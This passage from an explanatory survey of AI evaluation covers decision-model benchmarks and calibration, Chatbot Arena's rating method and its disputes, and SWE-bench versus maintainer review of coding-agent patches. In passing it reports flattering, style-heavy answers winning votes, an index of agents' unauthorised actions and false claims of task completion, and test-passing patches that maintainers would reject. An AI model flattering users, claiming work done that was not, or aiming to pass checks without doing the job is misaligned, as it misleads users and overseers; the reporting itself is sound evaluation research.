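At the default threshold, Qwen leads on the first three rows. After tuning, Jev leads on GoEmotions and ToxicChat, and Qwen's lead on UNFAIR-ToS shrinks from eight points to one. Jev's 20-point lead on AGB-DE, its largest in the study, falls to 2.5 points. Qwen scored zero on AGB-DE at the default threshold because it never gave a void clause a probability above 0.5.

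A model's rank at the default cut-off depends partly on how well its default happens to suit the data. The tuned scores are more relevant to buyers who have labelled examples, since they can tune the cut-off themselves. Other buyers have to use the default or guess a cut-off.

### Had Jev seen the MMLU questions?

Jev had one of its widest margins on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, where it scored 91.8% to Qwen's 81.7%. It got 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions right, against 91.3% of the rest, and scored 99% in college physics. This is odd because TypeSafe's own documentation lists arithmetic as a weakness, and Jev has no room to work through a calculation before it answers. Both open models scored lower on the calculation-heavy questions than on the others. Jev did too on C-Eval, a comparable Chinese exam set, where it scored 59.6% in high-school mathematics.

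The Bonn group ran two checks on whether contamination explained Jev's score. They first moved every answer option to a different letter. A model that had memorised which letter was correct for each question would have scored lower, but Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. They then hid the question and showed only the subject and the options. Accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above chance, so Jev had not simply learned to recognise the right option without the question.

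Neither check shows whether Jev has memorized questions together with their answers. Testing that would require changing the numbers in the problems and seeing whether Jev still gets them right, which the group left for later work. They consider exposure to MMLU the most plausible explanation, but cannot confirm it without access to Jev's training data.

A later paper, *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), found that open models matched Jev on decision datasets but trailed it on six well-known knowledge and commonsense tests. Most of that gap came from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. Jev would show this pattern if it had trained on those tests, as suspected, but also if it had broader knowledge. Leaving MMLU out of the Bonn count only changes it from 27 of 37 to 26 of 36, but other old English tests in the suite could have the same problem.

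### When one decision leads to the next

An agent makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Deußer and colleagues tested this kind of decision-making with five text-based games. At every step, the model received the current state and a list of legal actions, and the program carried out the action with the highest probability. An episode ended when the model finished the task, lost, or ran out of steps.

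| Game | Episodes | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Expert or optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 134 | 35.1% | 54.5% | 90.3% |
| TextWorld (searching and cooking) | 90 | 42.2% | 51.1% | 100% |
| BabyAI-Text (moving around a grid) | 250 | 20.8% | 16.8% | 100% |
| Blackjack (hands won) | 5,000 | 42.6% | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | 500 | 13.4% | 9.4% | 74.8% |

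Qwen, which had trailed on most single decisions, finished many more of the ALFWorld games than Jev. This is the only one of the five comparisons where the two models' intervals do not overlap. Qwen also won more of the TextWorld games, but that difference could be chance. It won 41 of the 60 games that involved finding something, against Jev's 23. In the 30 cooking games, Jev won 15 and Qwen won 5, mostly because Qwen kept cooking ingredients that the recipe didn't call for cooking.

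Jev lost so many ALFWorld games mainly because it repeated itself. On 44.7% of its steps, it took an action it had taken one or two steps earlier, with the same result. Qwen did this on 27.2% of its steps, and the expert program on 1.8%. In 21 of the games, Jev took the same useless action at least ten times in a row, although every request included the full history of what it had tried.

Single-decision accuracy is a weak guide here for two reasons. Errors compound, as they did with the 15 answers per document in AA-Paperclip. A test of single decisions also doesn't measure what a model does after a mistake, which can matter more than how often it makes one. Suppose model A picks the right action in 90% of situations, but repeats each wrong action until time runs out. Model B picks the right action only 80% of the time, but after a failure it tries something else, which also works 80% of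 the time, so it gets through 96% of situations within two tries. In a game with 12 situations to get through, A finishes 0.9¹² = 28% of games and B finishes 0.96¹² = 61%, even though a benchmark of single decisions would rank A first.

On BabyAI-Text, Jev chose the expert's action 52% of the time on the first step of a mission, but only 7% of the time from the seventh step on. That is worse than picking at random from the six available actions. By then it was usually walking into a wall. Qwen got stuck in the same way, so the problem is not limited to decision models.

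In Blackjack, where the player can see all the relevant information, Jev made the best choice 90% of the time and Qwen 84.9%. FrozenLake requires a player to work out where a slip might lead, and both models did little better there than random moves. Jev's failure largely disappeared when the researchers listed the possible landing places next to each option. They conclude that a program built around Jev should itself track what has already failed and spell out the consequences of each option.

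Calibration did not carry over either. On single multiple-choice questions, Jev's stated confidence and its accuracy differed by 0.028 on average. On ALFWorld its average confidence was 0.43, while it agreed with the expert on 17.9% of steps. (The expert searches rooms in a fixed order, so some of those disagreements were harmless.)

### Two user tests, two different winners

People who wanted to use decision models for a particular job ran their own tests. Two of these tests, both from October 2026, ranked Jev and OpenAI's decision model in opposite orders.

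The first task was reranking search results. A keyword search fetched 30 documents for each query, and a decision model then sorted them by relevance. hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026) reports scores on nDCG@10, which is 1 when the most relevant documents fill the first ten places in the right order and falls as they move down the list. Perplexity's model and Jev both scored 0.501, OpenAI's model scored 0.472, and the original keyword order scored 0.404. OpenAI's model scored lower than Jev on all three document collections, each time by more than chance would explain.

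For the second job, Saha had six models look for failures, such as a botched booking, in 100 conversations handled by an apartment-leasing agent. People had already labelled each conversation as a pass or a fail. OpenAI's model separated the passes from the fails best. Saha wanted at least 80% precision and 80% recall, the minimum for a useful alarm system, and three models could reach both at some cut-off.

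| | Reranking (hev mind) | Finding failures (Saha) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 923 queries, three public collections | 100 conversations, one leasing agent |
| Jev | 0.501 | Missed the 80% minimums |
| Perplexity | 0.501 | Met them |
| OpenAI | 0.472 | Met them, best separation |
| Liquid d1-ultra | Not tested | Met them |

A buyer who used the leasing test to choose a model for reranking, or the reverse, would have chosen badly. An earlier benchmark, JEVal, would not have helped much. GPT-6-Luna, the model behind OpenAI's service, had scored slightly higher than Jev on it, which agrees with the leasing result but not the reranking result.

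The reversal doesn't support a broader conclusion than that. Each test covers a single job. With 100 conversations, a handful of different answers could move a model across the 80% line. hev mind reused a prompt from earlier tests of other models and did not tune it for OpenAI's, while Saha tuned the cut-off for every model. hev mind also sells consulting services, and Saha's article advertises a paid course on evaluating AI. Neither sells any of the models, so their incentive is to attract readers more than to favour a particular model.

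How hev mind posed the question affected scores more than which of the leading models it used. Cloudflare's Clef Flash scored 0.498 when it judged one document at a time. When it was given all 30 at once, with a yes/no question about each, it scored 0.283, far below the score of the keyword ranking it was supposed to improve. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) compared eight decision models on spotting made-up answers, grading outputs and choosing tools. The leading models had similar accuracy there too, and differed more in how sensitive they were to a question's wording.

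The reranking test and a third user's test also show why baselines matter. In hev mind's main comparison, two specialist reranking models scored 0.511 and 0.504. Jev nearly tied with them at 0.502 when it scored documents one by one, and every other decision model did worse. In *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, Zinner (2026) tested whether a decision model could rank stories for a newsletter. Of 79 stories that the newsletter's own process had marked as important, Perplexity's model put 56 in the top half of the queue and Jev put 49 there. Two of the newsletter's existing scores put 57 and 64 there. The comparison favours those scores because the process that produced them also marked the stories as important, but it gave Zinner no reason to switch.

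### Confidence on bank messages, and on opposite questions

Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev sort customer messages into 77 categories. Jev sorted 79.5% of them correctly, and its stated confidence averaged 88.1%. Its answers were right 97.5% of the time when its stated confidence was 100%, but only 44% of the time when it was between 60% and 70%.

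The messages came from Banking77, a public dataset that the Bonn group also used. On a larger sample, the Bonn group got almost the same accuracy, 79.7%, and almost the same average gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.087 compared with Islam's 0.086. So two independent teams using different prompts both found that Jev is overconfident on this task.

The standard fix is *temperature scaling*, which replaces each probability *p* with *p*^(1/*T*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With *T* = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. This changes the model's confidence but not its top answer. When Islam fitted *T* on 50 labelled messages, the typical gap on other messages fell from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labelled messages lowered it only to 0.058, so a buyer can get most of the benefit from an afternoon of labelling.

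Scaling can't help with the 6.2% of messages where Jev gave the correct category a probability of 0, because no choice of *T* changes a zero. Jev reports probabilities to two decimals, so a 0 probably means anything below 0.005.

The correction also has to be refitted for each task, because Jev's probabilities are too extreme on some tasks and not extreme enough on others. Islam cites an audit by Rafe and Das in which Jev's probabilities for facts in police crash reports were not extreme enough. Islam also cites a test in which Jev had to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose face 1 every time, with an average confidence of 83%, and was right 19% of the time.

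You can check whether a model's probabilities agree with each other without knowing the correct answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 texts that each fitted exactly one of three labels, and asked for the probability that each label applied and, separately, the probability that it did not. The two should add up to 1, but Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels, asked separately, should also add up to 1, but they added up to 1.14.

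Qwen3.8-27B did worse than Jev. When Li and colleagues read its probabilities from the first word of its answer, those for a statement and its opposite missed adding up to 1 by 0.293, and the model rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write its probabilities down, the error fell to 0.122, and the model leaned towards accepting both. Changing the method made more difference than the remaining gap to Jev, so the result of a comparison that uses a single method depends on the method as well as the model. Jev's users can get probabilities that add up to 1 by asking one multiple-choice question instead of several yes/no questions about the same options, which do not give such probabilities.

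### An audit of the first 28 papers

In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) audited 28 papers on decision models from the first nine days after Jev's release, which they found by searching a preprint server on 24 and 25 September. Of these, 22 tested Jev, five built or tested similar models, and one counted public software projects that used Jev. Tang and Zheng read each paper in full and recorded what it compared, how, and with what statistics. They used language-model tools to help extract the figures, and the numbers in the audit's tables and findings were checked against the original papers in a second pass.

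Their main question was whether the new kind of output makes a model more accurate. Jev might do well because it returns probabilities over fixed options, or because TypeSafe trained a good model. To tell which, researchers have to compare Jev with an ordinary language model whose option probabilities are read the same way, as the Bonn group did with Qwen. Of the 27 papers that tested a model, 21 made no such comparison and instead let the language model write its answer.

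The five that did include one found little or no benefit from the output format. In the cleanest experiment, Yu and Yao gave the same underlying model the same training with and without a dedicated decision output, and both versions scored 0.761. Tang and Zheng conclude that the format has not yet shown an accuracy advantage of its own, but they do not rule one out.

Several papers reported that Jev was as good as a much larger model, but their tests were too easy to show a difference. In a network-management study by Delong Li's group, Jev and its rivals each got all 63 contract checks right, which a model with a true error rate of almost 5% could also do by luck. Yubo Li's group compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra as a judge of other models' answers, on tests of different difficulty. Jev trailed by only 1.3 points on RewardBench, but by 14.6 on JudgeBench and 19.8 on the hard part of RM-Bench.

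Tang and Zheng turned the recurring weaknesses into a 14-item checklist and scored the papers on nine items. They judged that they could not score the other five reliably from the texts. Each count below excludes unclear cases and papers to which the item did not apply.

| What a paper should report | Papers that did |
|---|---|
| A comparison with option probabilities from an ordinary language model | 5 of 26 |
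| If doubtful cases go to a stronger model: the same arrangement with a cheap language model in first place | 1 of 5 |
| A comparison with a model trained for the task, if there is enough labelled data | 7 of 13 |
| How far models differ on the test, with no claims of parity near the ceiling | Not scored |
| Whether individual decisions hold up when requests are repeated, reordered or reworded | 17 of 26 |
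| Whether answers change when the options' names are swapped | 1 of 27 |
| Where the data and labels came from | Not scored |
| Exact model version and date | Not scored |
| Confidence intervals or significance tests on the main results | 15 of 27 |
| Choices made after seeing the test data | Not scored |
| Calibration, if the paper relies on the probabilities | 13 of 17 |
| Accuracy among the most confident answers, task by task | Not scored |
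| Confidence cut-offs set without tuning on the test data | 7 of 7 |
| Speed with and without stored answers to repeated requests | 3 of 20 |

Sun and colleagues, the only team that checked the item on option names, found a serious fault. They gave Jev a written definition for each option, then swapped the names "yes" and "no" between the definitions. The swap should not affect a model that uses the definitions, but Jev's score for ranking cases correctly fell from 0.815 to 0.581, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

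Stored answers matter because Jev's main selling point is speed. In another study by Delong Li's group, Jev's typical time advantage over its rival shrank to less than a millisecond when the system reused stored answers for repeated requests.

Low counts are not very surprising in papers written within nine days, and Tang and Zheng warn against treating them as specific to this field. Nearly all the evidence also concerns one version of one model.

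### Ordinary language models as decision models

Later papers compared decision models with open language models that had no extra training for decisions, which most early papers had not done. Geuter and colleagues labelled the options with letters and read the probability that each language model gave to each letter. They tested the models on OpenDecisions, 2,352 questions that they built to resemble JevBench, and averaged accuracy and calibration into one score. Jev scored 80.1, Gemma 4 31B 79.6 and Qwen3.6-27B 79.0.

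Gemma reached that result only after the group used temperature scaling to correct its raw probabilities, which were badly overconfident. Before the correction, it scored 72.9. Size also mattered, since an untrained model with 4 billion parameters scored only 63.6.

Geuter and colleagues wrote OpenDecisions themselves, so their result on seven outside datasets is more convincing. Average accuracy there was 88.4% for Gemma, 88.3% for Qwen and 88.0% for Jev. Jev did better in the Bonn study, where it beat a newer Qwen on 27 datasets. But its clearest leads at Bonn included MMLU and WinoGrande, and Geuter and colleagues also found it ahead on that kind of test. The two studies had similar results on tasks where the text contains what a model needs for the decision.

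Geuter and colleagues then trained Gemma on 261,561 decisions, and its OpenDecisions score rose from 79.6 to 89.0, nearly nine points above Jev. The gain did not carry over to the seven outside datasets, where its average accuracy went from 88.4% to 88.2%. The group had used OpenDecisions to choose some of the training settings, and the training data included new questions from the same programs that generated part of the test. Some of the gain is real, since the trained model also scored well above Jev on JevBench's own leaderboard.

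*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, with numbered options instead of lettered ones. Without any training, the model got 81.4% of JevBench's 231 public questions right when its answers were read from its probabilities, and exactly the same share right when it wrote them out. This is further evidence that reading probabilities changes the speed and cost but not the accuracy. Letting the model reason for up to 4,096 tokens before answering raised its score to 94.8%, but removed most of the speed that makes decision models attractive.

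On the same 231 questions, Geuter and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86.6% for Jev and 91.8% for untrained Gemma 4 31B. Li and Wagle estimate that a 4-billion-parameter model costs about $0.046 per million tokens to run, close to Jev's price. Jev was about five points more accurate than the untrained model of that size. A version of Qwen3.5-4B that Geuter and colleagues had trained for decisions scored 85.7%, within a point of Jev.

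## Chat models ranked by public vote

Testers can mark a decision model's answers against a key, but most requests to a chat model, such as planning a weekend in Rome or making an angry email kinder, have no single right answer. In early 2023 researchers still compared language models mainly with exam-style tests such as MMLU. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Chatbot Arena* that these tests left out open-ended conversation. The tests' fixed questions were also open to contamination.

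Chiang and Zheng's group, based mainly at UC Berkeley, opened a free website called Chatbot Arena in April 2023 to rank models by public vote. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types any request and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. Nobody has to write an answer key, and the questions keep changing because visitors supply them.

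### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. The arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method that gives each competitor a rating and picks the ratings that best fit all the results. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess, if models A and B have ratings *a* and *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

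If A leads B by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 = 64% of the votes. With a 10-point lead, A should win only 51.4%. The formula also predicts results for two models that voters have never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time.

That last step assumes that one number can describe a model's strength, whatever people ask it. In a small test by Chiang and colleagues, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat on 97% of requests to program a game but only 53% of requests for film recommendations. The ratings therefore depend on what visitors ask for. They also depend on the statistical method used to rank the models. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that different methods can give different results on the same votes (*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these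 tips*, 2025).

The votes are reasonably good. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same answers blind, spending three to five minutes on each pair and checking facts online. The students agreed with the public in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. The public preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, while the two students preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. The public understated the stronger model's lead but got the order right. These models were far apart in quality, so the check provides little evidence about votes between closely matched models.

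### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and the arena listed it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Simon Willison reported this ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then corrected himself because Meta's announcement credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", a different model from the one it had released.

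The arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, they said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta told TechCrunch that it often tries several variants of a model, and an executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores.

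AINews reports that the released version ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released version 15th of 101 models at launch on a composite index of other benchmarks. The score of 1417 may well have been accurate for the model that received it, but it didn't help people who couldn't get that model.

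### Publishing the best of many variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many variants that developers tested in the arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected arena battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test variants anonymously, see the results and publish only the score it liked. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes competing models, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in few battles.

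Choosing the best score raises it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that 27 variants have the same true rating of 1300, and that the arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points. By chance some will come out above 1300 and some below. The expected value of the highest score is

true rating + *d* × standard error

where *d* is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For two variants *d* is 0.56, for ten it is 1.54 and for 27 it is 2.0. The best of the 27 is therefore expected to score about 1320, which is 20 points too high.

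A standard error of 10 is realistic for an early score. If we ignore ties, a model that wins about half its votes against opponents with precisely known ratings has a standard error of roughly 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. The error falls to 10 after about 1,200 votes, and the arena may list a model after 1,000. A difference of 20 points matters because the leading models are close together. In the first week of September 2026, the top ten were within about 15 points of each other, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

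Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real arena. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In its reply, Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical models overlapped, so their scores were not meaningfully different. This is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. Arena's stronger point is that this benefit shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points for the same case, so the two estimates of the effect of luck alone are close.

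The effect of testing variants that really differ is more disputed. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but their summary gives a conflicting figure of about 100 points for ten variants. Arena objected that such figures depend on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose.

Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the standard error is again 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²) = 18, and the best of 27 should score about 36 points above the average. About 25 of those points are real, and the other 11 are luck that fresh votes will remove.

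Arena considers the real part of the gain a good thing, since testing helps developers find their best model. That is fair if "best" means the model voters prefer. But a developer with 27 attempts may only be finding the variant whose manner pleases voters most, which a rival with one attempt can't do. Those 25 points don't help a buyer who wants something other than a pleasing manner.

### Who gets the data

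Developers also learn from the arena what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in 34% of battles. The highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

Last month's questions are useful because many of them recur. Of the prompts that Singh's group received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from training on arena data, the group trained a small model three times, changing only the share of that data in the training mix. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts taken from the arena, and on MMLU.

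| Share of arena data | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show how a model would perform in the live arena. ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with arena rankings, but that may not hold for a model trained on arena data. The experiment shows that training on such data can raise a model's score on arena-style questions without improving its general knowledge. It is still unknown how many points this training would add on the live site.

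Two other points in the dispute depend on definitions. Arena said that the paper gave open models an 8.8% share when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also denied that its policy on private testing was secret. The rules published in March 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, do allow anonymous tests with private results. However, Arena promised in the same reply that a future version would state explicitly that developers may test several variants.

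### What voters reward besides help

People tend to prefer long, well-formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a way to measure this, called *style control*. Besides a rating for each model, the regression includes the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. The length difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so 20 tokens matter more between two short answers than between two long ones. The regression then estimates how much of a model's success comes from style, and its rating reflects the rest.

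Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If LMSYS scaled the differences in the usual way, so that one unit is one standard deviation, then an answer that is one unit longer than its rival gains about 43 rating points. It would win 56% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. Some models moved a long way in the ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for length and formatting |
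|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

Three models that shared sixth place ended up 14 places apart in the ranking that controlled for length. That ranking isn't necessarily the right one. A model that works through a problem step by step writes more and is also more likely to be correct, and the regression may attribute some of that benefit to length.

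Tone matters too. Arena later had a language model label the tone of each answer, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked a model to insult them. These win rates don't control for model quality, so very positive answers may have won partly because better models wrote them. Controlling for tone and emojis as well as formatting lowered the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7.

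The labels do not separate flattery from general cheerfulness, so these figures cannot measure the effect of flattery alone. A commenter on the blog thezvi who looked at Maverick's winning answers listed "Start by praising the user" as the first step to winning on the arena.

Voters may not notice errors equally well in every answer, so a pleasant style could distort the rankings. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

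### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Arena has adopted some of the five changes that Singh and colleagues asked for. Its current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, compares with them as follows:

| Requested change | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers still receive the results of anonymous tests privately |
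| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose models for battles so as to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list of models retired from battles |

Two other rules address what went wrong with Llama 4. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in, which reduces the effect of luck in the earlier test. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Neither rule stops a developer from testing many variants and choosing the one voters like most, and Arena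 still gives developers conversation data from these tests.

Since November 2025, Arena has also published a *rank spread* next to each model's rank, showing the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow. This is useful at the top, where scores can be very close. In the September figures, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes between the two models, though Fable 5 costs twice as much per token.

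*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. The service's customers include the companies whose models Arena ranks. This makes outside checks more important, though it doesn't show that the rankings are biased. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, which makes some checks possible.

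### What a vote represents well

One such check supports the arena's basic design. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and new voters arrived with higher standards. Yet among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat, so voters had not changed their minds about which model was better.

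An arena rating is therefore a fairly stable guide to which of two models people prefer, but it is poor at showing whether they are satisfied with either. A typical model from August 2024 would have won about 78% of votes against one from May 2023, yet over the same period the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%. Even when ratings are stable over time, the order of closely rated models can be unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite work by Huang's group showing that removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first.

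The arena is most useful when the user's preference is what matters and the user can judge an answer by reading it. This applies to a company choosing a model for a general consumer chatbot and to someone who wants help with wording, ideas or everyday explanations. Early arena conversations were mostly of this kind. They averaged 1.3 turns, with prompts of about 95 tokens and answers of about 269.

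Public votes are a worse guide to real use when faults take time to appear, as with a legal summary that omits a clause or a program that fails a week later. Chiang and colleagues warned that their users were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, that chat requests might not resemble professional use, and that votes measured helpfulness but not safety. A pooled rating may also differ from the preferences of any one company's customers.

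Arena has since added tests for some of what votes miss. In March 2026 it reported on BullshitBench, a test of whether models object to questions based on nonsense. The share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91% across more than 80 models. In October Arena launched an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion by AI agents. A person comparing two chat answers would be unlikely to see any of these behaviours. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes the index as a measure of safety in real use.

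## Coding agents that pass tests and work that maintainers accept

A visitor to Arena can't easily tell whether a program in a chat answer works, but a computer can check by running it. Early coding benchmarks for language models did this with very small programs. Each problem in HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, requires one short Python function, which is run against a few tests. Professional programmers mostly change large programs that other people wrote, often starting from a vague complaint, and somebody else then decides whether to accept the change.

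Companies now sell *coding agents* for this kind of work. A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called a *harness*, that lets the model search and edit files, run commands and react to the results.

### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests agents on real work from 12 open-source Python projects. Anyone can report a problem with such a project by opening an *issue*. A programmer with a fix submits it as a *pull request*, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark turns this history into tasks:

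1. The builders pick an issue that programmers have already fixed, and restore the project's code to its state before the fix.
2. The agent gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase. It does not see the human fix or the tests.
3. The agent edits the files. Its changes together form a *patch*.
4. The grader runs two sets of the project's own tests on the patched code. Tests in one set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. Tests in the other set passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch broke anything else.
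5. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets. The agent's score is the share of issues it resolves.

In one task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed when a user gave it the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). The hidden test calls the function with that expression and checks that it returns the right result.

This was a large advance on HumanEval. Real users had run into the problems, and the agent had to find the relevant lines in a large codebase before changing them. Epoch AI considers the set-up realistic because a model receives the information a maintainer would see. Grading is also cheap and needs no human judge.

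Many of the original tasks were unfair, however. In one, a user of the scikit-learn library had noticed that a setting called "copy" did nothing. To pass the hidden test, an agent had to add a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each, and removed the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. The final selection of 500 tasks became SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

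Most of the 500 tasks are small. The programmers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes to fix, and only 45 would take more than an hour. Scores also depend heavily on the harness. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% in one early harness and 28.3% in a later one. A leaderboard that mixes harnesses therefore ranks combinations of model and harness, and the models may rank differently in the harness a buyer uses.

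### What the tests leave out

A unit test runs a piece of code and checks the result. It can't show whether the next programmer can read the code, whether the patch changes unrelated files, whether the documentation still matches the code, or whether the new code follows the project's conventions. Maintainers care about all of this because they will have to work with the code for years.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, examined how much these omissions matter in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the hidden tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge.

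Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing errors. In one, the main function was still wrong. The patches that passed were still useful, since the reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of them mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards. Because the comparison covers a single model, it can show a gap between passing tests and being mergeable, but not whether that gap differs between models.

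### Maintainers judge 296 patches

In a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (PRs are pull requests), METR (2026) paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they normally would, without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

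Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divides each model's score by this baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 points lower than the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote a mergeable patch on about 23%. Maintainers would therefore have merged about 40% of the patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human-written patches.

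The comparison with human patches is not quite fair to the agents, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human patches had already been reviewed and revised. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the agents. The study also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests. A check of 27 tasks found one exception.

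The order of the models may have changed too. METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at, as estimated from a fitted curve.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
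| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
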